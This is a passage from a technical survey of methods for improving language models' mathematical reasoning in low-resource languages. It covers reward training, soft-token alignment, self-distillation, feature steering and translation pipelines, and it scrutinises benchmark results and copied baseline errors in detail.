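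Reward-based training is one response to this problem. The model generates its own answers instead of copying solutions written by someone else, and training makes the better answers more likely. The weights then tend to stay closer to their starting values.

### Rewarding agreement with English

*MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024) rewards answers in other languages that agree with the model's English ones. The model answers the same question once in English and several times in another language, such as Thai. An existing translation model then scores how closely each Thai answer matches the English one. Training uses either Direct Preference Optimization, which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the higher-scoring one, or Proximal Policy Optimization, which uses the score as a reward for each answer. The average gain was 16.2 points on MSVAMP, 6.1 on MGSM and 13.3 on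 MNumGLUESub, another set of math problems.

The score measures agreement rather than correctness, so the method depends on the English answer usually being right. It also needs enough good answers in the other language to learn from. When other researchers applied MAPO to Qwen3-4B with long reasoning traces, the model answered only 1,148 of 9,000 questions in other languages correctly, even with 20 attempts at each. They thought this shortage of correct answers explained the weak results on harder tests.

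### TAPO: separate rewards for reading and reasoning

The simplest reward gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *TAPO* that this reward can teach a model to guess. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Swahili problems with GRPO, a method that generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's Swahili score on MGSM rose from 13.0 to 39.0. But on a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber, it wrote about cages for birds. It still gave the right answer, 3, by picking out the numbers and the word "half".

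TAPO has the model translate the question into English before reasoning, then rewards the translation and the reasoning separately. The translation's reward is its score on a translation metric. The best results came from ChrF++, which measures overlap in short character sequences with the original English question. The reasoning's reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A response without a translation in the required place receives no reward.

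Adding the two rewards together would cause a problem. If all eight answers in a group are right, they differ only in their translation scores, and training would discourage correct reasoning that happened to follow a slightly worse translation. TAPO therefore compares each part with the same part of the other answers:

A_trans = (R_trans − mean) / standard deviation

A_reason = (R_reason − mean) / standard deviation

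A_reason applies to the tokens of the reasoning. The tokens of the translation get a blend, α · A_trans + (1 − α) · A_reason, with α = 0.25, so a translation counts as good mostly when it leads to a right answer. These are the MGSM scores for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Version | Swahili | Telugu | Five trained languages | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.2 | 19.9 | 44.8 | 63.0 |
| Question alignment | 6.4 | 10.8 | 29.1 | 47.6 |
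| Reward for the right answer only | 40.9 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 76.4 |
| TAPO | 49.0 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 77.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from reward training in general. The translation reward adds only 1.5 points on average over the trained languages, though it adds 8.1 in Swahili. Scores also rose in languages without training data, for example from 77.7 to 85.0 in German. The trained model still writes a translation and reasons in English, so TAPO in effect teaches a model to translate for itself. Before any training, a translation by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash helped Qwen2.5-3B much more than its own translation did.

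### Integrated training of translation and reasoning

Translation metrics can miss a detail needed to solve a problem. In an example from *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one translation turned "parallelogram" into "quadrilateral", which made the problem unsolvable. It still scored higher on the metric COMET than the correct translation did (0.872 versus 0.831).

Their method rewards a translation by whether the translated problem can still be solved. It starts from English problems alone:

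1. The model attempts each English problem several times, and the problems it solves reliably go on to the next step.
2. It writes several translations of each problem into Thai, for example.
3. It tries to solve each Thai version while reasoning in English. A translation gets a reward of 1 if at least one attempt succeeds.
4. It solves the Thai versions that passed, now reasoning in Thai. A correct answer gets 1, a wrong answer in proper Thai gets 0.1 and anything else gets 0.
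5. If every Thai attempt fails, it tries again with the first 200 or so tokens of a correct English solution as a hint.

The first step matters because an attempt in step 3 can fail either because the translation is bad or because the problem is too hard. Adding this step cut the share of good translations that wrongly received no reward from 31.3% to 5.2%. The test in step 3 is lenient, since a translation that changed the robe into a bird cage but kept the numbers would still pass.

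The first version, *Self-Improving Multilingual Long Reasoning via Translation-Reasoning Integrated Training*, appeared in February 2026 and reported an average lead of 7 points over several baselines on MMATH, a multilingual set of competition-style problems. The revised version leads a reward for right answers in the right language by 10.3 points, averaged over three models. These are its results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai:

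| Training | Right answer | Right answer, reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Reward for the right answer | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus a small reward for language | 55.6 | 55.5 |
| Translation and reasoning, no filter or hints | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| R3S | 63.7 | 63.7 |

Qwen3-4B reasons in English by default, and rewarding it for using the question's language lowered its accuracy by about 7 points. R3S recovered that loss, but not on the smallest model, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, which scored 36.2 with R3S and 41.9 when it could reason in English. All five languages have plenty of text, so it isn't clear that the method would work in Swahili, where a small model may be unable to write a solvable translation.

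Other reward methods compare the model's work with an English reference. In *Gained in Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues first train on translated English questions and answers. A judge model that sees the English reference answer then picks the better of two answers. According to *AdaMame* (2026), this method and another called M-Thinker need an English trace for every problem, unlike the integrated training. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that M-Thinker cut Qwen3-4B's English score from 51.4 to 25.2, while R3S, which also trains on English problems, raised it to 68.8.

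### Matching soft tokens

*Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (He, Park and colleagues, 2026) acts on the vectors more directly. It aligns the model's state across languages just before the model outputs a word, because the similarity between languages in the middle layers fades in the last layers, where the model has to produce a word in a particular language.

Suppose the model gives the next token a probability of 0.7 for the Swahili *miti* and 0.3 for the English "trees". Its soft token is 0.7 times the embedding of *miti* plus 0.3 times the embedding of "trees". In general, with E[v] as the embedding of token v and p̃ as the probabilities of the 30 most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1:

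e_soft = Σᵥ p̃(v) · E[v]

The researchers average the soft tokens over the whole trace and answer, which gives one vector ē for the Swahili version and one for the English. The training loss adds the distance between them to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

loss = L_next-token + λ · (1 − cos(ē_Swahili, ē_English))

The English vector stays fixed, so training moves only the Swahili vector. The alignment term has a weight λ of 0.5. At λ = 1.0, the model scored below the untrained one on MGSM because the alignment term outweighed the rest of the loss.

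The training set, M-s1k, contains 1,000 hard problems with long traces that Gemini 2.0 Flash translated into other languages. These are results for Qwen3 models in percent, where the first two columns cover Swahili and the others are averages over seven languages:

| Training | MGSM, 4B, Swahili | MGSM, 8B, Swahili | MGSM, 4B | AIME 2024, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 59.4 | 74.0 | 31.1 |
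| Translated traces | 47.2 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 34.8 |
| Translated traces and soft tokens | 53.5 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 38.5 |

Translated traces account for most of the gain in Swahili. Soft tokens added 6.3 points with the 4B model but only 1.6 with the 8B one. The 4B model's Thai score fell from 83.4 to 80.6, so the method can still lower scores in a language the model handles well.

Several ablations support the design. Over four benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 45.7 with translated traces alone and 48.3 with soft tokens. It averaged 46.0 when only the final answer was aligned and 46.1 when the last layer's hidden states were aligned. MidAlign, an earlier method that aligns the middle layers, gave 46.3, which would make sense if those layers were already close. When Chinese replaced English as the fixed side, the Swahili score on MGSM fell from 53.5 to 40.6.

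The trained model reasoned in the question's own script 98% of the time. Training the 4B model on the same 1,000 questions with English traces instead lowered its MGSM average from 74.0 to 65.3. Lasbordes and colleagues found the opposite in Swahili, but they used far more training data.

### Self-distillation across languages

In distillation, a student model learns to match the predictions of a teacher model. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model for both. The student receives only the problem in a language such as Yoruba, while the teacher also receives the problem's English version and an English solution.

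The student writes an answer ŷ. At each token n of that answer, both compute probabilities for the next token, p_S and p_T, and training moves the student's towards the teacher's:

loss = (1 / |ŷ|) Σₙ D(n), where D(n) = Σᵥ p_S(v) · log(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

The student gets a correction at every token, whereas a reward for the right answer gives it one number per attempt, which in Yoruba is nearly always 0. The student also learns from its own writing, including its mistakes, rather than from a translated trace it would never have produced.

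The training data were 500 English problems, with the questions translated into 17 African languages by Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers made the models reason in the language of the question and counted a problem as solved if any of 12 attempts was right. These are the averages on AfriMGSM:

| Model | Before training | Reward for the right answer | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 | 9.2 | 15.5 |
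| Qwen3-4B | 19.2 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 | 19.2 | 23.6 |

Self-distillation helped where rewards did almost nothing, but scores remain low even with 12 attempts. In Swahili, the 8B model's best language, the score fell from 69.2 to 66.8. Some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. During training, accuracy rose with the share of answers in the required format, with an average correlation of 0.63 for the 1.7B model and 0.84 for the 4B model. A model that learns to use the required format will score higher even if it solves no more problems.

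### Training only some layers

*SLAM* (2025) tries to limit the damage by changing less of the model. The method compares how strongly neurons respond during reasoning in different languages to find the layers most responsible for understanding those languages. Training then changes only the feed-forward parts of those layers, which process each token separately. It takes a single stage, an approach that failed for Zhu and colleagues when they mixed their data and trained every weight. The tests were mainly on Llama 2 and mathematics. Average accuracy was higher than the baselines', but some languages gained at the expense of others.

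### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

The last method uses sparse autoencoders and changes no weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a quantity or a requirement. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made autoencoders for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

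To improve reasoning in Korean, they took problems that the model solved in English but not in Korean. They listed the strongest feature at each token of both solutions and kept those that appeared only in the English ones. They dropped the most common half, which tend to reflect general writing habits, and the rarest tenth. For each remaining feature f, the weight w_f is its average strength in correct English solutions minus its average strength in correct Korean ones. While the model writes a Korean solution, they add the following to the hidden state at every token, where d_f is the feature's direction and α sets the strength:

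Δh = α Σ_f w_f · d_f

The researchers used 311 of the competition problems in MATH500. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy changed as follows when English was the reference.

| Benchmark | Language | English score | Before | With steering | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Thai | 56.9 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 11% |
| MATH500 | Korean | 56.9 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 42% |
| MATH500 | Vietnamese | 56.9 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 41% |
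| MGSM | Thai | 89.6 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 36% |
| MGSM | Korean | 89.6 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 15% |
| MGSM | Swahili | 89.6 | 75.6 | 79.2 | 26% |

The 25–33% of the gap that Song and colleagues report closing with steering reflects Gemma's averages on these two benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering closed between 3% and 11% of the gap on MGSM. Its Swahili score rose from 15.2 to only 19.6, against 95.2 in English, which suggests that stronger features can't help enough when the model can't understand the question.

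The evidence that these particular features matter is mixed. Suppressing them during English reasoning lowered accuracy from 56.9 to between 50.2 and 54.0, while suppressing random features left it at about 55. Steering with random features lowered the Korean score, but in Vietnamese it gave 52.3, slightly better than the chosen features. The Thai gain on MATH500 amounts to three problems. The researchers also chose the features based on which benchmark problems the model got right, so gains on new problems could be smaller.

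### What each method needs in the target language

| Method | Needed in every target language |
|---|---|
| Translate-training | Questions and solutions |
| Question alignment | Questions paired with English versions |
| MAPO | Questions, and a translation model that covers the language |
| TAPO | Questions with known answers, usually with English versions |
| Integrated training (R3S) | None, since the model writes its own translations |
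| Soft Token Alignment | Questions and full reasoning traces, paired with English ones |
| Self-distillation | Questions paired with English versions and English solutions |
| Feature steering | Questions with known answers, also in the reference language |

Full traces cost by far the most. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) translated long traces into 44 languages, with fewer than 5,000 examples in each, to test how far training on so few examples carries over to other languages. If it carries over well, developers would not need parallel traces for every language they want to support.

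## Which approach scores higher on models without long reasoning?

On models that answer after a few lines of working, encoder stacking has scored higher than translation in most published comparisons. The size of the lead is uncertain because the stacked models were trained on the task in every language while the translators were not, and because some papers reused translation scores from earlier papers instead of measuring them.

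Huang and colleagues ran the broadest side-by-side test in their MindMerger paper. The reasoning model was Llama 2 7B with English training for the task at hand, which for mathematics means MetaMath. In the translation pipeline, NLLB-200-3.3B turned each question into English and the same model answered it. The untreated model received the original question. These are the averages over all languages in each benchmark:

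| Method | MGSM | MSVAMP | X-CSQA | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 38.3 | 47.4 | 51.3 | 68.7 |
| Translation | 50.6 | 50.9 | 52.3 | 75.1 |
| LangBridge | 50.2 | 52.0 | 36.1 | 76.5 |
| Question alignment | 49.6 | 57.2 | 52.3 | 73.5 |
| MindMerger | 57.3 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 78.4 |

MindMerger scored highest on all four benchmarks. The other two alignment methods did not clearly beat translation. Question alignment scored 6.3 points higher than translation on MSVAMP but lower on XNLI, and LangBridge scored 15 points below the untreated model on X-CSQA.

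LangBridge's low scores on X-CSQA have little to do with language, since its English score also fell, from 76.3 to 44.4. Ruan and colleagues later trained LangBridge on multilingual data and paired it with LLaMAX2, a version of Llama 2 that covers many more languages. The combination scored 56.7, slightly above the 55.0 of LLaMAX2 alone, so the earlier low score probably comes from LangBridge's original English-only training.

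### How much of this could be chance

MGSM has only 250 questions per language. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50 on 250 problems in one language has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. For an average over ten languages, which covers 2,500 answers, the margin is about 2 points, and for the difference between two such averages it is about 2.8 points. These figures treat every answer as independent. The ten languages share the same 250 problems, which makes the real margins wider. Two methods also answer the same questions, which makes the margin for their difference narrower.

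By this standard, translation, LangBridge and question alignment are tied on MGSM, with scores within one point of each other. MindMerger's lead of almost 7 points is too large to be chance. MSVAMP has 1,000 questions per language, which halves the margin of error for a single language to about 3 points.

### Low- and high-resource languages

Averages over all languages hide the main difference between the methods. On the math benchmarks, the low-resource languages are again Bengali, Thai and Swahili:

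| Method | MGSM, low | MGSM, high | MSVAMP, low | MSVAMP, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 6.9 | 51.8 | 15.2 | 61.2 |
| Translation | 41.2 | 55.1 | 47.4 | 52.3 |
| LangBridge | 45.5 | 52.3 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| Question alignment | 37.5 | 54.9 | 48.1 | 61.3 |
| MindMerger | 53.5 | 59.0 | 53.1 | 63.5 |

Huang and colleagues did not group the languages of X-CSQA and XNLI, so the next table separates, for each benchmark, the four languages in which the untreated model did worst from the others. They are Swahili, Urdu and Hindi on both benchmarks, plus Arabic on X-CSQA and Thai on XNLI.

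| Method | X-CSQA, weakest four | X-CSQA, other 12 | XNLI, weakest four | XNLI, other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 28.6 | 58.6 | 51.6 | 75.0 |
| Translation | 42.7 | 55.5 | 66.3 | 78.3 |
| LangBridge | 30.9 | 37.8 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| Question alignment | 35.5 | 57.9 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| MindMerger | 47.9 | 65.4 | 70.6 | 81.3 |

Translation raised scores in the weak languages by 14 to 34 points. In the stronger languages it lowered scores on MSVAMP and X-CSQA, with the largest loss in German on MSVAMP, where the score fell from 63.9 to 43.9. Ruan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same translator and reasoning model and saw a similar drop, from 63.7 to 46.5, so the loss is unlikely to be a misprint. MindMerger is the only method that scored above the untreated model in all eight columns.

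Translating only the Bengali, Thai and Swahili questions on MSVAMP would have raised the pipeline's average from 50.9 to 57.1, level with question alignment and 3.3 points behind MindMerger. The same rule would not have helped on MGSM, where translation also raised the Japanese score by 13 points and the Chinese score by 8.

### What a better translator adds

Huang and colleagues ran the translation pipeline with four translators. The table shows the pipeline's MGSM score with each translator, alongside that translator's spBLEU score for translating ordinary Swahili sentences into English.

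| Translator | MGSM, low | MGSM, high | MGSM, all ten | MGSM, Swahili | spBLEU, Swahili to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100-418M | 35.6 | 49.5 | 44.7 | 38.8 | 26.6 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 42.0 | 50.1 | 47.1 | 49.6 | 34.1 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 39.5 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| NLLB-200-3.3B | 41.2 | 55.1 | 50.6 | 37.6 | 46.3 |

The average math score rises by 6 points from the weakest translator to the strongest. In Swahili, however, NLLB had the best spBLEU but the lowest math score, 12 points below M2M100-1.2B. NLLB was built to translate single sentences, and word problems usually have several, so it may drop or merge sentences. A translator's quality on ordinary sentences is a poor guide to how well it will work in a math pipeline for a particular language.

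MindMerger can use the encoder of any of these four systems, so it can be compared with translation by the same system. Its lead over translation shrank as the translator improved, from 10.5 points with M2M100-418M to 9.2 with M2M100-1.2B, 8.3 with NLLB-200-1.3B and 6.6 with NLLB-200-3.3B. All four systems date from 2022 or earlier, and none of the comparisons in this section pairs these reasoning models with a translator as strong as the language models of 2026.

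### A fault in the translation baseline

English questions need no translation, so the pipeline should score exactly as high on them as the untreated model. In four of the six comparisons in the MindMerger paper it falls short by 2.6 to 6.5 points, and in one by more than 8:

| Benchmark and model | English, untreated | English, translation pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM, Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 65.5 |
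| MSVAMP, Llama 2 7B | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| X-CSQA, Llama 2 7B | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| XNLI, Llama 2 7B | 90.0 | 87.4 |
| MGSM, Llama 2 13B | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| MGSM, Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 69.7 |

The appendix gives the same prompt template for both conditions on the math tasks, so the prompt wording can't explain this. The numbers more likely come from different copies of the model. One appendix table has a second row for an untreated model, with an English score of 65.5. The numbers in that row all match those of the untreated model that Zhu and colleagues trained for their paper on question alignment.

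A single result also can't be 65.5, because each of the 250 questions is worth 0.4 points and the nearest possible scores are 65.2 and 65.6. The number was probably an error in the earlier paper that Huang and colleagues repeated.

The Mistral row has a similar problem. Eight of its ten translation scores are not multiples of 0.4. They would be possible on MSVAMP, where each question is worth 0.1 points. German is also oddly far below French, Russian and Spanish, as it is in the 7B model's MSVAMP results. The row may come from the wrong benchmark, or it may average several runs.

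Correcting the English score for translation on MGSM from 65.5 to 68.8 changes little. The ten language scores average 50.9, not the published 50.6, and the correction raises the average to 51.2, which still leaves MindMerger 6 points ahead. The fault matters more as a reason to look for an independent measurement, which Ruan and colleagues provide. In their run the English scores match exactly, at 68.4, but translation averages only 43.1. Their Japanese score is 28.4, compared with 49.2 in the MindMerger paper, and their Chinese score is 34.8, compared with 46.8. The two groups used the same translator and the same reasoning model, yet their averages differ by more than 7 points, and the run without the English fault gave translation the lower score.

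### Giving the model both versions of the question

A prompt with both the original question and its English translation makes stronger use of translation and needs no further training. Huang and colleagues tested it on all four benchmarks:

| Test | Translation only | Original and translation | MindMerger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, low-resource | 41.2 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| MGSM, high-resource | 55.1 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
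| MSVAMP, low-resource | 47.4 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| MSVAMP, high-resource | 52.3 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| X-CSQA | 52.3 | 53.1 | 61.0 |
| XNLI | 75.1 | 63.2 | 78.4 |

This prompt did as well as MindMerger in the high-resource languages on both math benchmarks. Translation had hurt scores there mostly because it removed the original question. In Bengali, Thai and Swahili, the original question adds little because MetaMath can barely read it, and MindMerger still leads by 6 to 10 points.

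The same prompt lowered scores on XNLI below those of the untreated model. Even the English score dropped from 90.0 to 80.8, although the English prompt just contained the same pair of sentences twice. The XNLI model had learned to classify one pair in a fixed format, and the repetition seems to have lowered its accuracy.

### The stacked models had practised the task

MindMerger's connector trained on machine-translated examples of the task in every language: 30,000 per language for mathematics, 8,888 for X-CSQA and 2,490 for XNLI. The translator had no such practice. The MGSM average shows how much depends on it:

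| Translated math problems per language | MindMerger, low-resource | MindMerger, all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | 42.6 |
| 100 | 30.5 | 43.2 |
| 1,000 | 39.1 | 47.6 |
| 5,000 | 47.5 | 52.7 |
| 10,000 | 51.6 | 56.0 |
| 30,000 | 53.5 | 57.3 |

Translation scored 50.6 overall and 41.2 in the low-resource languages. MindMerger starts to score higher somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 problems per language, so a developer with less data than that would do better to translate.

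The comparison still has some value, since anyone with a translation system can produce such data once and reuse it. But the translation pipeline could have had similar help. For example, researchers could have trained the translator on pairs of math questions, but none of the papers compared here did so.

MindMerger's lead came from reading questions better in other languages, not from more practice with mathematics in general. Its English score on MGSM was 66.8, no better than the untreated model's 68.8. Huang and colleagues also trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B on the same translation pairs and translated problems, plus the English problems used to train MetaMath, in several orders. The best order, with the English problems last, averaged 51.1, about the same as translation and 6 points below MindMerger. The same data therefore helped more when it trained a small connector than when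 it trained the full model.

The pattern is different for models that had less English math training. In experiments by Uemura and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B alone scored 76.0 on the English MGSM questions, compared with 82.4 with MindMerger and 85.6 with MERLIN. English questions don't need a multilingual encoder, so part of the gain must come from training on the task. A translation pipeline built on the unmodified Gemma 2 would lack that training.

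### Four more models

In their XBridge paper, Bu and Feng compared translation with encoder stacking on four reasoning models. Their translation pipeline also translates the answer back, and its reasoning model had extra training on English problems. The scores are MGSM averages over ten languages, and the XBridge column uses the language model's English answers.

| Model | Translate-training | Translation | MindMerger | LayAlign | XBridge |
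|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 37.3 | 44.2 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 45.6 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Aya-23-8B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 59.6 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.8 |

Translation beat translate-training on every model, though by only half a point on Qwen2.5-7B. Encoder stacking beat translation by 9 to 12 points on MetaMath and Qwen2.5-7B, and by 2 to 6 points on LLaMA3-8B. On Aya-23-8B, Cohere's 23-language model, translation scored higher than both MindMerger and LayAlign. That result comes mostly from English, where translation scored 57.2 and MindMerger 48.0. Over the nine other languages, the three methods scored within a point of each other.

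The translation pipeline's English scores again look too low. On MetaMath, the pipeline scored 53.2 in English, while MindMerger scored 67.2 on the same model. The extra English training seems to have made MetaMath, a specialised math model, worse.

Qwen2.5-7B may have lost accuracy in the same way. The pipeline scored 74.4 in English, whereas Song and colleagues measured 95.2 on the same benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B before they steered it. In the nine other languages the pipeline averaged 58.0, or 78% of its English score. If an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B also kept 78%, it would average about 74 after translation, compared with 69.5 for MindMerger and 70.5 for XBridge. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different prompts and the 78% may not hold for another model. Even so, the choice of reasoning model behind the translator could reverse the ranking.

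Encoder stacking is faster than translation. Bu and Feng found that the translation pipeline ran at 0.55 times the speed of the language model alone, XBridge at 0.66 and MindMerger at 0.85. Part of the pipeline's extra time goes to translating the answer back, which a user who needs only a number could skip.

### Copied results and reruns that disagree

The ST-Merge paper by Li and colleagues repeats the MindMerger paper's translation scores of 50.6, 50.9, 52.3 and 75.1 on the four benchmarks, so these scores add no new evidence about translation. The main XNLI table in the ST-Merge paper gives the pipeline's English score as 81.4, but the appendix gives the original 87.4.

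Another error shows how such rows get copied from paper to paper. The main MGSM table in the MindMerger paper has LangBridge's German, French and Russian scores in the wrong columns, although an appendix table has them right. The ST-Merge and MERLIN papers have the same three scores in the same wrong columns.

Copying can also mix results from different models. For X-CSQA, Li and colleagues list LayAlign at 62.3 and their own system at 62.5. Ruan and colleagues obtained the 62.3 with LLaMAX2, while Li and colleagues say they used MetaMath as the reasoning model in all their experiments. The 0.2-point difference is therefore not evidence that either design is better.

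When different groups did run the same methods on MetaMath-7B, their MGSM averages varied:

| Measured by | Untreated | Translation | MindMerger | LayAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 38.3 | 50.6 | 57.3 | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | 37.9 | 43.1 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Li and colleagues | – | – | 57.0 | – |
| Bu and Feng | 36.7 | 44.2 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| Uemura and colleagues | 36.1 | – | 51.1 | 25.1 |

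The untreated model's scores are the most stable, staying within about 2 points. Three groups report about 57 for MindMerger, but one of them, Ruan and colleagues, tested the original trained model rather than training a new one. Li and colleagues' 57.0 is for their own version of the design, which weights the mapped vectors and the question equally.

Uemura and colleagues trained MindMerger on 3,000 translated problems per language, which is consistent with its lower score in the MERLIN paper. In the MindMerger paper, training on 1,000 problems gave a score of 47.6 and 5,000 gave 52.7, so 3,000 should give about 51.

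A shortage of data can't explain LayAlign's score of 25.1, because Ruan and colleagues got 38.8 when they left out the math training. In the MERLIN paper, LayAlign also scored only 43.2 on English questions, while the unmodified model scored 63.6. The added parts must have been disrupting a model that worked well without them, so the training had probably failed. The score is therefore not a fair measure of the design, and a reader who saw only the MERLIN paper would wrongly conclude that LayAlign is worse than leaving the model unmodified.

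### African languages

The largest gains from alignment are in African languages, and there the comparison with translation is missing. These are the AfriMGSM averages over 16 languages from Uemura and colleagues, whose alignment methods all used Gemma 2 9B:

| System | Average |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B alone | 19.8 |
| Question alignment, light version | 27.8 |
| SLAM | 36.9 |
| MindMerger | 37.7 |
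| MERLIN | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 |

The figures for question alignment and SLAM are averages of their 16 language scores, because the published averages of 33.7 and 39.0 don't match those scores. The light version of question alignment trains small added matrices instead of the full model. With MERLIN, a 9B open model scored almost as high as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. On AfriXNLI, the African-language version of XNLI, Gemma 2 alone scored 40.3 and GPT-4o scored 64.3. MindMerger and MERLIN both scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

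Uemura and colleagues did not test Gemma 2 on questions translated into English. The nearest evidence comes from *IrokoBench* (Adelani and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AfriMGSM and AfriXNLI and also tested models on questions machine-translated into English. Translation narrowed the gap to English for larger models trained mainly on English, such as Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Those models are three and almost eight times the size of MERLIN's 9B base model, and they had no extra training on the task. This supports translation for African languages in general, but it doesn't show whether translation would beat MERLIN on the same base model.

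Gemma 2 9B answers 76.0% of the English MGSM questions correctly. As a rough estimate, if a bad translation always leads to a wrong answer, a translator must translate two-thirds of the questions in African languages correctly for Gemma 2 to match MERLIN's average of 50.6%. It must translate 54% correctly for Ewe and 34% for Wolof. No translator would be good enough for Swahili, because MERLIN's 76.8% is already above Gemma 2's English score. With a version of Gemma 2 that had the same math practice as MERLIN and scored 85.6% in English, the average requirement would drop to 59%, and a translator that got 90% of the Swahili questions right would match MERLIN there too.

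## Which approach scores higher on models trained to reason at length?

On models that write long reasoning traces, the published evidence favours translation, but the only alignment methods it covers are those that rely on training. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It uses Qwen3-4B, the same model as the stage-by-stage analysis of the language gap, which Kang and Kim also worked on.

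They tested the model in ten languages on four sets of questions. Three are PolyMath's low, medium and high levels, with 125 problems per language in each. The fourth is a set of 257 questions per language on mathematics, science and engineering from MMLU-ProX-Lite, a reduced version of MMLU-ProX.

In the translation condition, GPT-4.1 translated every question into English and the unmodified Qwen3-4B answered it. In three other conditions, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B no translator and trained it with one of three methods: question alignment, TAPO (which rewards the model's own translation and its reasoning separately), or plain reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, an English collection of mathematics problems, and GPT-4.1 translated them into Arabic, Thai and Swahili.

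| Method | PolyMath low | PolyMath medium | PolyMath high | MMLU-ProX-Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 64.4 | 32.1 | 19.8 | 63.5 | 44.9 |
| Question alignment | 62.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 | 59.8 | 43.0 |
| TAPO | 61.2 | 36.1 | 23.4 | 61.3 | 45.5 |
| Reward for the right answer | 63.7 | 35.8 | 23.0 | 61.4 | 46.0 |
| Every question translated | 88.6 | 35.8 | 24.2 | 72.9 | 55.4 |

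Translation added 10.5 points on average, while the best of the three training methods added 1. More than half of translation's gain came from the low level, where the problems are easy enough that misreading them is the main obstacle. On the medium level, translation and plain reinforcement learning tied.

The translation baseline is also cleaner than those in the older comparisons, because the pipeline's English scores exactly match the untreated model's on all four test sets.

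### Languages absent from training

The gap between the methods is widest in low-resource languages that were not in the training data. These are scores on PolyMath's low level:

| Method | Swahili (in training) | Telugu | Yoruba | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 32.5 | 66.7 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Question alignment | 38.4 | 63.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| TAPO | 39.2 | 61.3 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Reward for the right answer | 29.6 | 65.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
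| Every question translated | 84.8 | 81.9 | 78.4 | 88.5 |

Out of 125 Yoruba problems, the untreated model solved about 11, the model with question alignment about 3, and the model given translated questions 98. Question alignment and TAPO both taught the model to translate the question into English first. This may lower its score in a language it can hardly read, because it then reasons from its own bad translation.

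Even in Swahili, which was in the training data, question alignment and TAPO gained only 6 to 7 points (seven to eight problems), while translation gained 52 points.

Other researchers have got better results from training. On MGSM in Swahili, Qwen2.5-3B trained with TAPO scored 49.0, and Qwen3-4B trained by He and colleagues scored 53.5. MGSM is about as hard as PolyMath's low level, so these results suggest that training can do more in Swahili than Kang and Kim's runs show. Both scores are still more than 30 points below the score with translation.

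### How far the comparison can be trusted

The translator, GPT-4.1, was a much stronger model than the one that did the reasoning. It also translated the training questions for the other methods, but only the translation condition used it at test time. A weaker translator would narrow the lead, as it did for Hämmerl and colleagues, whose small NLLB model lowered most scores. In Yoruba, though, even a poor translator would help. Qwen3-4B scored 95.7 in English and 8.5 in Yoruba, so translation helps once about 9% of the questions are translated correctly. In Arabic, where the untreated model scored 89.3, about 93% must be translated correctly.

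GPT-4.1 also translated the PolyMath problems into Yoruba and Zulu, so at test time it was translating its own text back into English. People reviewed the Yoruba and Zulu questions in MMLU-ProX-Lite, so that test gives a rough check on whether this affected the results. The table shows how much translation closed the gap to English on each test.

| Language | PolyMath low | MMLU-ProX-Lite |
|---|---|---|
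| Yoruba | 80% | 67% |
| Zulu | 92% | 80% |
| Swahili | 83% | 88% |

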